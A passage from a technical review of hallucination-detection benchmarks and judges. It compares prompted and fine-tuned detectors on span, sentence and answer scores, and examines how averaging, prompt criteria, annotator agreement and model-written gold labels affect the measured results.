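GPT-5-mini may also have had an advantage on the biographies and Mu-SHROOM, where its leads are largest. GPT-5 retrieved the evidence for both, and although all the detectors received the same evidence, a model closely related to GPT-5 might be able to use it more easily. GPT-5-mini also came first on FaithBench and the translations, where GPT-5 retrieved nothing, but by smaller margins.

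### What the averaging does to the ranking

SHAM-Bench averages F1 over examples, so a detector apparently gets full credit for every clean response that it leaves unmarked. This greatly affects scores on RAGTruth, where most answers are clean. *SOPO* reports that a tool called TruLens had a response-level precision of 0.228 and recall of 0.925 on RAGTruth's test answers, so at most 25% of those answers (0.228/0.925) can contain a hallucination. A detector that never marks anything would then score at least 0.75, compared with GPT-5-mini's 0.603.

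That comparison misleadingly makes GPT-5-mini look worse than useless on this set. With pooled scores, a detector that flags nothing gets 0, and the gap between GPT-5-mini and LettuceDetect also changes. The table compares the pooled scores in *SOPO* with the averages in SHAM-Bench.

| RAGTruth task | GPT-5-mini, pooled | GPT-5-mini, averaged | LettuceDetect, pooled | LettuceDetect, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
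| Summaries | 0.439 | 0.541 | 0.446 | 0.695 |
| Answers | 0.472 | 0.603 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Data-to-text | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.614 |

On summaries, the two detectors score the same when the scores are pooled but differ by 15 points when they are averaged. Averaging may not explain the whole change, because the prompts for GPT-5-mini differed between the two experiments. But the direction of the change makes sense, because LettuceDetect finds few of the hallucinations in summaries and marks few summaries that have none.

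Nearly all of the older summaries, by contrast, contain a hallucination, so flagging everything would get a sentence score of about 0.91. None of the detectors beats that. The PsiloQA classifier, which flags nearly all of the summaries, has the best score at 0.906. GPT-5-mini gets 0.885 and MiniCheck 0.875.

### Why trained detectors do badly elsewhere

Huang and Lane attribute the reversal to the share of hallucinated text in each detector's training data. The PsiloQA classifier was trained on data in which 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, and it marks far too much of the text in RAGTruth's answers, with a precision of 0.05. The RAGTruth Llama was trained on summaries with few hallucinated words, and it still marks few words in datasets where many more are hallucinated.

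A little probability theory shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a classifier learned from text in which a share t of the words is hallucinated, and now reads text in which the share is s. If hallucinated words look the same in both datasets, and so do supported words, the classifier's probability p for a word should be corrected to p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)].

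For RAGTruth's summaries t is 0.03, and for the older summaries s is 0.47, so the odds should be multiplied by about 29. Without this correction, the classifier would give a word in the older summaries a probability of only about 3% when it should be 50%, and would leave the word unmarked at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The explanation fits the PsiloQA classifier well, but not LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect was trained on the same data as the RAGTruth Llama, yet on the older summaries its average recall is 0.75 and its precision 0.52, so it isn't flagging too little there. These summaries come from models that predate chat models, and their errors probably look different from anything in RAGTruth. If so, the assumption behind the formula fails. FAVA doesn't fit neatly either. It scored only 0.235 on FAVABench, which its own creators built. FAVA was trained on inserted errors, while FAVABench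 contains errors that models made on their own, so the kind of error may matter as well as the amount.

Detectors that reason before they answer seem to carry over better to new tasks and datasets. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's question answering alone raised a detector's F1 on data-to-text from 0.722 to 0.814. Hallucinated responses are far more common in data-to-text, so the detector can't simply be reproducing the hallucination rate in its training data, but the same annotators labeled both tasks. In a harder test that also changed the dataset, the 4B detector in *SOPO*, trained only on RAGTruth, reached a span F1 of 0.739 on PsiloQA. A 2B detector in *Beyond Document Grounding* that had PsiloQA in its training data scored about the same, 0.732, although the two tests may have used different parts of PsiloQA.

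So the poor results of trained detectors in SHAM-Bench may be due more to these particular detectors, none of which reasons before answering, than to training in general. A prompted judge hasn't been fitted to a particular detection dataset, but it tends to mark too much text as hallucinated on every task.

### What reasoning adds to the marks

Huang and Lane ran three prompted models with and without reasoning. They also tried MIPROv2, a program that rewrites a prompt and picks the version with the best F1 on a few labelled examples.

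| Prompted model | Span F1 without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and an optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.446 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.383 | 0.425 | 0.435 |

GPT-5-mini improved on all six tasks, with the largest gain on data-to-text, where its score rose from 0.321 to 0.528. Step-by-step reasoning should help with data-to-text because the judge has to compare many small details with a structured record.

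Qwen3-4B's larger gain has a different source. About five sixths of it comes from the two tasks that are entirely RAGTruth. On clean responses, its average F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.67. A clean response scores 1 if nothing is marked and 0 otherwise, so Qwen3-4B wrongly marked something in 87% of them without reasoning and in 33% with reasoning. Reasoning slightly lowered its score on four datasets with many hallucinations (the translations, the biographies, Mu-SHROOM and the older summaries). OLMo-3-7B, by contrast, marked too little. Reasoning raised its average on hallucinated responses from 0.28 to 0.39 but lowered its score on RAGTruth's mostly clean answers from 0.670 to 0.538.

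The gain also appears in pooled scores, so averaging alone doesn't explain it. In *SOPO*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.436 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.362 for the ordinary version. Its precision was higher (0.418 against 0.302), while its recall was almost the same (0.457 against 0.450). The reasoning version of a larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 0.448, compared with 0.265 for the ordinary version, and both precision and recall were higher. The reasoning and ordinary versions were trained separately, so other differences may contribute. Reasoning models don't always score higher, since Qwen3-8B, an earlier reasoning model, scored 0.278, less than the smaller Qwen3-4B without reasoning.

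Optimizing the prompt did very little for spans overall, and it lowered the score on open questions for all three models. Huang and Lane had set aside only five examples for each combination of dataset and task, and they suspect that the program fitted the prompt too closely to these. With its optimized prompt, OLMo-3-7B's score on RAGTruth's answers rose from 0.538 to 0.790, but its score on data-to-text fell from 0.495 to 0.360. Roughly 36% of the data-to-text responses contain no hallucinations, so a detector that marked nothing would also score about 0.36, and the new prompt had apparently led the model to mark little or nothing.

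### Right place, wrong extent

Huang and Lane checked which gold spans overlapped with any of GPT-5-mini's marks, to separate missed hallucinations from marks of the wrong length. Of the 10,066 gold spans, 7,542 (74.9%) overlapped with a mark. Marks that were too long had 23 more words than the gold span on average, and marks that were too short had 31 fewer.

These differences are big for responses that average 97 words, with about 10 hallucinated words each. A mark can be 31 words too short only if the gold span is longer than 31 words, so some annotators must have marked whole sentences or more, whereas the prompt asked for the shortest possible spans. In an extreme example from *Enoki*, the annotated span is a 118-character sentence in which only the name "Waze" is wrong. A detector that marks exactly those four letters gets a character F1 of about 0.07.

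The sentence scores support the same interpretation. On one translated patent in SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini scored an F1 of 0.08 on spans and 1.00 on sentences. Across the six tasks, it scored 0.498 on spans and 0.691 on sentences.

Still, the 74.9% comes from a lenient measure. An overlap of one word counts as a match, so a judge that marked every word would score 100%. The measure also leaves out marks on text that the annotators thought was fine, which were GPT-5-mini's main weakness on RAGTruth.

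That leaves 2,524 gold spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort them by cause:

| Cause according to GPT-5.4 | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 is right, annotators wrongly marked about 1,600 of these spans, and GPT-5-mini missed only about 900 real hallucinations, or 9% of all gold spans. But no person checked GPT-5.4's decisions. It comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini and may make the same errors, so it could well accept some of GPT-5-mini's mistakes as correct. The category is also broad, covering reasonable inferences, duplicate spans and stray fragments as well as text that the source directly supports. The 64% is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, though it is high enough to justify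 inspecting them.

The other causes are more informative about the judge because they involve small departures from the source, which a judge has to read both texts closely to notice. In overgeneralization, a response turns a narrow statement in the source into a broad one, such as a general rule drawn from a single case. An unsupported detail might be a restaurant's "casual" atmosphere when the record leaves that field empty.

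### Code that is new and correct

Everything in SHAM-Bench is ordinary prose, though some of the sources are structured records. *Beyond Document Grounding*, by a team that includes LettuceDetect's creators, extends the test to source code and the output of developer tools, along with research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. The team made 74,285 new examples, half of them with hallucinations:

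1. They start with a correct answer. For code, this is the real fix for a problem that someone reported on GitHub.
2. A language model proposes one or more small replacements, each as a pair of original and hallucinated text.
3. A program applies the replacements, so the position of every error is known exactly. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for instance, the label covers only the invented name `set_active_device`.
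4. The program discards an attempt if the original text occurs more than once, if the edit covers too much of the answer, or if the "invented" name appears in the evidence. About half of the attempts on code survive the automatic checks.

The test set uses code repositories, papers and articles that don't appear in the training set. The team also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set with the help of a model and kept 2,015.

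| Source of evidence | gpt-oss-120b, prompted | Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.666 | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| Research papers | 0.602 | 0.749 |
| Tool output | 0.331 | 0.719 |
| Code | 0.177 | 0.602 |

The prompted judge does reasonably well on documents but badly on everything else. The team wrote a prompt specifically for code to see whether it would help.

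| Detector on code | Precision | Recall | Span F1 | Marked text relative to gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code prompt | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 | 3.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, code prompt | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 1.0 |

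With the general prompt, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, found more of the hallucinated text than the fine-tuned model did, but also marked six times as much text as it should have.

Much of this extra text was correct new code. The general prompt defines a hallucination as text that the context doesn't support. This works for summaries, because everything in a good summary is in the source, but a code change has to add something new. If a user asks for a time limit on a download function, for example, the answer might add a parameter called `timeout`. The parameter isn't in the repository yet, so a judge that looks for it there will label it a hallucination. The right test is whether the new lines do what the user asked and whether the functions they call but don't define exist.

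Missing evidence causes similar mistakes. A repository is too large to fit in the prompt, so a correct answer may call a function whose definition the judge can't see. The team tried to prevent this by adding the definitions of functions that the answers use, including those from outside libraries. In a small check, a reasoning judge still treated cut-off context as proof that a name was invented. The same judge also made location errors, because it sometimes quoted text that didn't match the answer exactly. But the low precision comes mostly from selection errors, and the prompt written for code raised Nemotron's precision only from 0.108 to 0.132.

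Sentence and answer classifiers have the same difficulty. On whole code answers, the 7B MiniCheck had a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. Flagging every answer gives the same scores, since 50.3% of the answers contain a hallucination. Three other classifiers, HHEM-2.1-Open, Lynx-8B and Granite-Guardian, had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66, slightly worse than flagging everything. The fine-tuned Qwen had an F1 of 0.835 on whole answers.

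### What a detector can learn from inserted errors

The fine-tuned Qwen does much better than the others on code, but it was trained on errors produced by the same procedure as the test errors. In the code examples, people wrote the original fix and a model wrote the replacement, so a detector could do well partly by detecting changes in style. On RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, the same detector has a span F1 of 0.574, slightly below the older LettuceDetect's 0.589. Both prompted judges are open-weight models, and a stronger commercial model might be better at judging what a code change is supposed to do.

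ToolHACE, the dataset of answers written from the output of software tools, shows how easily inserting errors can leave clues that reveal them. It has 48,741 examples, most of them with errors that Ivanov and colleagues created by editing either the tool's output or the answer. One type of error is an offer to do something that no available tool can do, such as booking a table. In an early version, 99% of these answers ended with a sentence that began "Would you like", so a detector could recognize them from those words alone. It could recognize two other types by the length of the answer. Ivanov and colleagues removed these clues by rewording the endings and adding answers of the same kind without errors.

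Their unusual span score counts a mark only if its IoU with a gold span is at least 0.75. The score covers only hallucinated answers for which the detector named the right type of error, so missed or misclassified hallucinations don't lower it.

| Detector | Span F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, trained on RAGTruth | 0.442 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.443 | 0.720 |
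| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.658 | 0.650 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 0.678 | 0.659 |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on ToolHACE | 0.647 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 0.790 | 0.954 |

On spans, the prompted judges beat the detectors trained on RAGTruth by more than 20 points and match a token classifier trained on ToolHACE itself. On whole responses, that classifier beats them by almost 30 points. The span score leaves out examples where the judges fail to notice or classify an error, so these failures show up only in the response score. Adding worked examples to the prompt makes little difference, changing the span scores by between −0.02 and +0.003.

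The judges' span scores were lowest, between 0.51 and 0.56, on answers that contradict the tool's output. The gold span in these answers is usually a single wrong value, so marking one extra word fails the match. The judges scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on offers that no tool can fulfil, where the gold span is often a whole sentence.

*HalluPeer* uses inserted errors that are much harder to check. A language model altered sentences in human-written reviews of machine learning papers, and the detector has to compare each review with its paper.

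| Score | GPT-5.2, prompted | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reviews, F1 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentences, F1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Tokens, F1 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Spans with exact boundaries, F1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Spans with any overlap, F1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.2's score on whole reviews is weak evidence that it can detect errors, because half of the reviews contain an error and flagging all of them would score 0.67. Imprecise span boundaries also matter less here than in SHAM-Bench. Counting any overlap as a match raises GPT-5.2's span score by only 12 points and leaves it 32 points behind the fine-tuned model, so most of the gap comes from marking the wrong text or missing errors.

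The fine-tuned detectors don't seem to depend on the quirks of one editing model. When Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead of Qwen, the F1 for finding them changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors could still be recognizing machine-written edits in general, because every version of the test has those.

Real errors are a better test than inserted ones. Annotators found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 unaltered reviews, and Qwen3-32B, trained only on inserted errors, detected all 20, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If each error is in a different review, that makes about 250 false alarms, and its precision would be only about 7%, compared with 96% on the altered reviews. Much of the drop occurs because half of the altered reviews contain an error but fewer than 2% of the unaltered ones do. Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated statement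 from the paper and the detector labeled it as the reviewer's error.

### The newest models

There appear to be no published span-level results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The newest commercial models in this section's tests of hallucination marking are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

*JuICE* comes closest to the current frontier, although it covers cultural and linguistic errors rather than hallucinations as such. A typical error is a story set in Bangladesh in which the character goes to a coffee shop instead of a roadside tea stall. The judges read long responses about four countries without any source text. The IoU threshold for spans is only 0.2, so spans match despite most differences in extent.

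| Prompted judge | Span F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Labelling sentences is hardly easier than marking spans here, so these judges mainly fail to recognize the errors. Claude Opus 4.7, the most cautious judge, is right 77% of the time when it flags a sentence, but it finds only 24% of the sentences with errors. The ranking may favour Google's and OpenAI's models, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 proposed some of the errors that people then confirmed. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people found themselves.

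## How good the labels themselves are

Every score so far counts a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the gold label. But some disagreements occur because the annotators made a mistake or used different criteria from the judge, and these make the judge look worse than it is. For labels on whole answers, a second annotator's labels help estimate how much worse. There is less evidence on spans, and language models now write many of the span labels, so a detector's score may only measure its agreement with another model.

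### How far people agree on spans

Two people who read the same text agree more often on whether it contains a hallucination than on which words to mark. RAGTruth's first two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. For PsiloQA, the average IoU between three people's marks was 0.77, which corresponds to a character F1 of about 0.87. A judge that marked text as well as one of these people would therefore probably score an F1 of roughly 0.87 against another's marks.

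Many of these differences concern only where a mark begins and ends. Marks on "1987" and "in 1987", for example, have an IoU of just 0.57. A majority vote, as in Mu-SHROOM, hides such differences. If only one of three annotators marks a phrase, the phrase counts as correct, and a judge that agrees with that annotator loses precision.

Chat models agree only moderately with skilled annotators in marking data-to-text errors, translation errors or propaganda techniques, yet they make mistakes at a similar rate. They disagree partly because two defensible marks on the same sentence can differ, and partly because each notices things the other misses. A low span F1 against one set of human marks is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model's marks are bad.

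Checking the labels directly would be better, but most attempts start from cases that a model disputed, as in the review by Seo and colleagues and GPT-5.4's check of the missed spans in SHAM-Bench. These reviews find labels that count unfairly against a model, but they don't catch errors that both the annotators and the models overlooked, such as a false date. To get an unbiased estimate of label quality, a second person has to label a sample without seeing the first person's labels.

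### A second annotator for whole answers

Valjakka and colleagues did this for answers to questions. They took 300 questions from the datasets TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them.

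Both applied the factual correctness criterion. They compared each answer with the dataset's short reference answer, then looked up further details on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web if necessary. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false. "I am not sure" is unhelpful but isn't a hallucination, because it makes no false claim.

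The two annotators gave the same label to 271 of the 300 answers, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many answers as before but chose them at random. If one annotator flags a share a of the answers and the other a share b, then

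pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this experiment, chance agreement (pₑ) is about 0.50, so kappa is (0.903 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA (0.69) than on HotpotQA (0.83), although the intervals are wide.

Kappa depends on how common hallucinations are. If each annotator had flagged only 10% of the answers, pₑ would be 0.82, and the same raw agreement of 90.3% would give a kappa of 0.46. In RAGTruth, 43% of the responses contain a hallucination. If both annotators flagged about that share, the raw agreement of 91.8% gives a kappa of about 0.83. People therefore seem to agree about equally well on whole answers in the two datasets. Raw agreement on tokens would be much less informative, because often only a few percent of tokens are hallucinated,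 and two people who marked almost nothing would agree on nearly every token.

### How the criterion in the prompt changes the labels

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven models label the same 900 answers, and used the first annotator's labels as the gold labels. Two of these models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, had also each written a third of the answers.

The first prompt was for judging faithfulness. It defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and ruled out the use of outside knowledge. The second was for judging factual correctness. It counted only contradictions and false specific details, so a detail wasn't a hallucination just because the reference didn't mention it. It also included a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to work through.

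The table adds up the results for the three answering models. According to the gold labels, 499 answers are clean and 401 contain a hallucination. A false alarm is a clean answer that the judge flagged.

| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | Misses | Kappa | False alarms, factual prompt | Misses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 0.72 | 54 | 58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 0.21 | 76 | 47 | 0.73 |
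| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 0.43 | 58 | 66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 0.52 | 65 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 0.47 | 51 | 136 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 0.31 | 95 | 122 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 0.29 | 26 | 260 | 0.32 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the clean answers. It flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, so its raw agreement with the annotator was 52% but its kappa was only 0.02. With the factual prompt, it flagged 15% of the clean answers and did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7.

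Most of GPT-5.4's false alarms are probably correct under the prompt's criterion, which was to flag anything that the reference doesn't support. A reference of one or two words supports very little, so these false alarms don't show that GPT-5.4 is a poor judge of faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored well with the same prompt, perhaps because it applied the instruction less literally. No annotator labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show which model applied the criterion better.

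The factual prompt doesn't remove all the errors, and every judge missed more hallucinations with it. This makes sense because a judge looking for unsupported claims can flag a false extra detail without knowing it is false. When true additions are allowed, the judge has to know whether the detail is true. The weakest judge, Llama-3-8B, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations with the factual prompt. All seven judges had passed a check with six simple cases, so even Llama-3-8B could follow the rule when the facts were easy.

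The factual prompt is also longer and more detailed than the faithfulness prompt, and that alone might have helped. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual prompt and a detailed faithfulness prompt, then ran GPT-5-mini with these and the two original prompts.

| Criterion (kappa for GPT-5-mini) | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

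The criterion accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding detail made almost no difference to the factual prompt and made the faithfulness prompt worse, presumably because the judge applied the wrong criterion more thoroughly. A third, even longer factual prompt didn't consistently improve results for any of the stronger judges. In the short factual prompt, one sentence is enough to explain that true information missing from the reference isn't a hallucination.

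### Removing the true additions

If judges flag correct answers because of their extra details, deleting those details should stop the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had labelled clean. One answer states that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", while the reference contains only "Melbourne".

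GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer to the part that answers the question. It could only delete words. People then checked the shortened answers without seeing the judge's labels and rejected two. The other 138 went from an average of 48 words to 16.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers and 32 of the shortened ones, so the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Shortening removed the false alarm for 45 answers and introduced one for 4 others. Extra details therefore cause more than half of these false alarms, but not all of them. Some of the shortened answers may still contain additions, because the reviewers checked only whether the core of the answer remained.

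A few of the false alarms may also be due to errors in the gold labels. Both annotators accepted an answer about painted Greek and Roman statues that describes an ancient technique called "flesh-toning". That name may well be invented. If it is, the answer contains a hallucination and GPT-5-mini was right to flag it, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

### How much of the error belongs to the labels

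The agreement between the two annotators gives a rough estimate of how many gold labels are wrong. Suppose that each annotator mislabels a share e of the answers and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.903,

which gives an e of about 0.05. A perfect judge would then disagree with the gold labels on about 46 of the 900 answers.

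Claude Opus 4.7, with the factual prompt, disagreed on 112 answers, or 12.4%. If its mistakes are also independent of the annotator's, its true error rate x satisfies

x(1 − e) + e(1 − x) = 0.124,

so x is about 0.08. About a third of its measured error would then come from the labels. This is only a rough figure, because people and models tend to stumble over the same difficult answers. When both annotators overlook the same false detail, it looks like agreement, and the labels are worse than the estimate suggests.

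The share also depends on answer length. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text, most of them answers to TruthfulQA. Valjakka and colleagues computed kappa with the first annotator separately for complete and cut-off answers.

| Labels compared with the first annotator's (kappa) | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.81 | 0.58 |
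| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These three judges agree with the first annotator on complete answers about as well as another person does, so we can't use the labels to show that the judges are worse than a person. The judges seem worse on cut-off answers, but only 87 of those answers have a second human label.

The main reason appears to be the length of the answers rather than their missing endings. The three judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers with at most 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers with 96 tokens or more. A long answer usually contains more claims, and a mistake about any one of them can change the label. The annotators could also look up details, while the judges apparently had only the reference and their memory.

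All of these labels are for whole answers, so none of the figures carry over directly to tokens or spans. A judge can give an answer the right label while objecting to the wrong claim in it. Using the wrong criterion would probably cause more errors in span labels, since each true addition would be falsely marked, whereas five true additions in one answer cause at most one false alarm. RAGTruth's annotators marked unfaithful text, so the risk there is instead that a judge relying on its own knowledge will accept a true addition it should mark.

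### Labels made by comparing words

In some research on hallucination detection, a program makes the gold labels, rather than people or chat models. It compares each answer with the reference answer and counts it as correct if the two are similar enough. A common measure of similarity is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Valjakka and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on their 900 answers. Even with a cut-off tuned on similar answers, it reached a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on which model had written the answers. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.10. Several earlier studies used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5, which would flag many long, correct answers like these.

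They also tried an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. At its usual cut-off, it flagged 468 of the 499 clean answers, since a full sentence rarely follows from a reference like "Melbourne". Kappa was 0.05 at most. A detector scored against such labels gets credit for predicting which answers are long, even if it can't recognize hallucinations.

### TokenHD, a pipeline of model-written labels

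Human labels are particularly expensive for mathematics, where an annotator has to follow each solution to find out where it goes wrong. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe TokenHD, which leaves nearly all of this work to models:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem.
2. Four models, called critics, read each solution, if necessary several times, and quote the fragments that they consider wrong. The critics are GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.
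3. A program searches for each quote in the solution. If it finds no exact match, o4-mini rewrites the quote to match the original and the program searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. Every token that overlaps a quoted fragment gets a 1, and all others get a 0. Averaging over a critic's readings gives each token a score between 0 and 1.
5. A weighted average combines the scores of the four critics.
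6. A filter removes solutions with a wrong final answer in which the critics found no error, and solutions on which the critics agree too little.
7. A small Qwen3 model, used as a token classifier, learns to predict the combined scores from about 49,000 examples.

The third step deals with location errors, which were common for some critics. Only 27% of R1-Qwen3-8B's quotes and 44% of QwQ-32B's matched the solution exactly, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1. Most of the differences were in formula formatting or paragraph breaks. For instance, a critic might quote `7 × 8 = 54` where the solution has `7 \times 8 = 54`. Rewriting the quotes raised the average share that matched from 64% to 98.1%. However, the program only checks that the rewritten quote occurs somewhere in the solution, so a quote could pass the check and still be in a different place from the one the critic meant.

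The weights in the fifth step matter because the critics differ in quality. With equal weights, an error that only the best of the four critics notices gets a score of 0.25, which is below the cut-off of 0.5. TokenHD instead learns the weights on a small validation set. If āᵢₖ is critic k's score for token i, and sᵢ is the token's reference score, the program chooses weights wₖ that add up to 1 and minimize the average of

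(sᵢ − Σₖ wₖāᵢₖ)².

On solutions with errors, learning the weights raised the token F1 of the combined labels from 60.2 to 78.2 percent. With only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, it raised F1 from 70.0 to 78.8 percent, so the two weaker critics did not improve the labels once the program had learned the weights. But a detector trained on the combined labels did better than one trained on labels from o4-mini alone, which is some evidence that the critics detect different errors.

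Hallucinated tokens are rare, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way would tend to give low scores. Min and colleagues correct for this in the last step by multiplying the loss for hallucinated tokens by the share of clean tokens, and the loss for clean tokens by the share of hallucinated ones. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are hallucinated, each of them counts 19 times as much as a clean token. This weighting makes the detector mark text more readily, which helps on solutions with errors and can hurt on those without.

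### What the 0.6B detector's win means

The gold labels for testing come from GPT-5 and o3, which mark the solutions the same way the critics do. The table gives the results on Math-500, a set of competition problems. F1 covers only solutions in which the two models found an error. The last column covers solutions with a correct final answer and no marked error, where a detector should mark nothing.

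| Model | Role | Token F1 on solutions with errors | Tokens wrongly marked in clean solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | writes gold labels | 86.7 | 0.3% |
| o3 | writes gold labels | 82.0 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini | critic | 71.4 | 0.1% |
| TokenHD, 8B | trained detector | 64.6 | 1.3% |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | trained detector | 63.6 | 5.2% |
| QwQ-32B | critic | 55.1 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | critic | 46.6 | 1.4% |
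| Qwen3-0.6B | untrained | 9.9 | 1.1% |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B on all four sets of mathematical problems, without having to write out any reasoning or quotes. QwQ-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters and helped label the detector's training data.

But the 0.6B detector beats QwQ-32B only on solutions that contain errors. On correct solutions, it wrongly marks 5.2% of the tokens, over 20 times as much as QwQ-32B. On AIME-2025, a harder set, it wrongly marks 10.7%, while QwQ-32B marks 0.7%. QwQ-32B would be better for someone who mostly checks correct solutions and wants few false alarms, although it is far slower. The 8B detector is a better compromise than the 0.6B detector, since its F1 is similar and it wrongly marks a quarter as much text on Math-500.

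The detector's performance also depends on the kind of errors it was trained on. When Gemini-2.0-Flash rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions to Math-500, the 8B detector's F1 fell from 64.6 to 41.4. On programming problems from Code-Elo, it scored 49.4, and adding labelled code to the training data raised this to 73.6.

### GPT-5 and o3 as their own examiners

GPT-5 and o3 have the highest scores in the table, but they also wrote the gold labels. Min and colleagues average the two models' marks and keep the tokens with an average above 0.5. If each model marks a solution once, the average is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the gold label contains exactly the tokens that both models marked. In that case, GPT-5's recall is always 100%, even if it misses hallucinations, and it loses points only for tokens that it marked and o3 didn't.

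On that assumption, the two scores also show how well the models agree. With a recall of 1, precision is F1 / (2 − F1), which is about 76 percent for GPT-5 and 70 percent for o3. The F1 between the two models' own marks is the harmonic mean of these precisions, or about 73 percent. o4-mini scores almost as high against the gold labels, at 71.4 percent, so most of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini could come from GPT-5 having written those labels. The calculation is rough, because F1 is averaged over solutions and the models may have marked each solution more than once.

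The training data isn't fully independent of the test either. Min and colleagues use different models as critics and as labellers so that the detector doesn't simply learn to reproduce the labellers' judgements. But they fit the critics' weights to reference scores on the validation set, which apparently also come from the labelling models. A critic whose judgements resemble those of GPT-5 and o3 therefore has more influence on what the detector learns. Three of the most important models here (GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini) are also from OpenAI, as is GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the solutions.

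### When model-written labels are good enough

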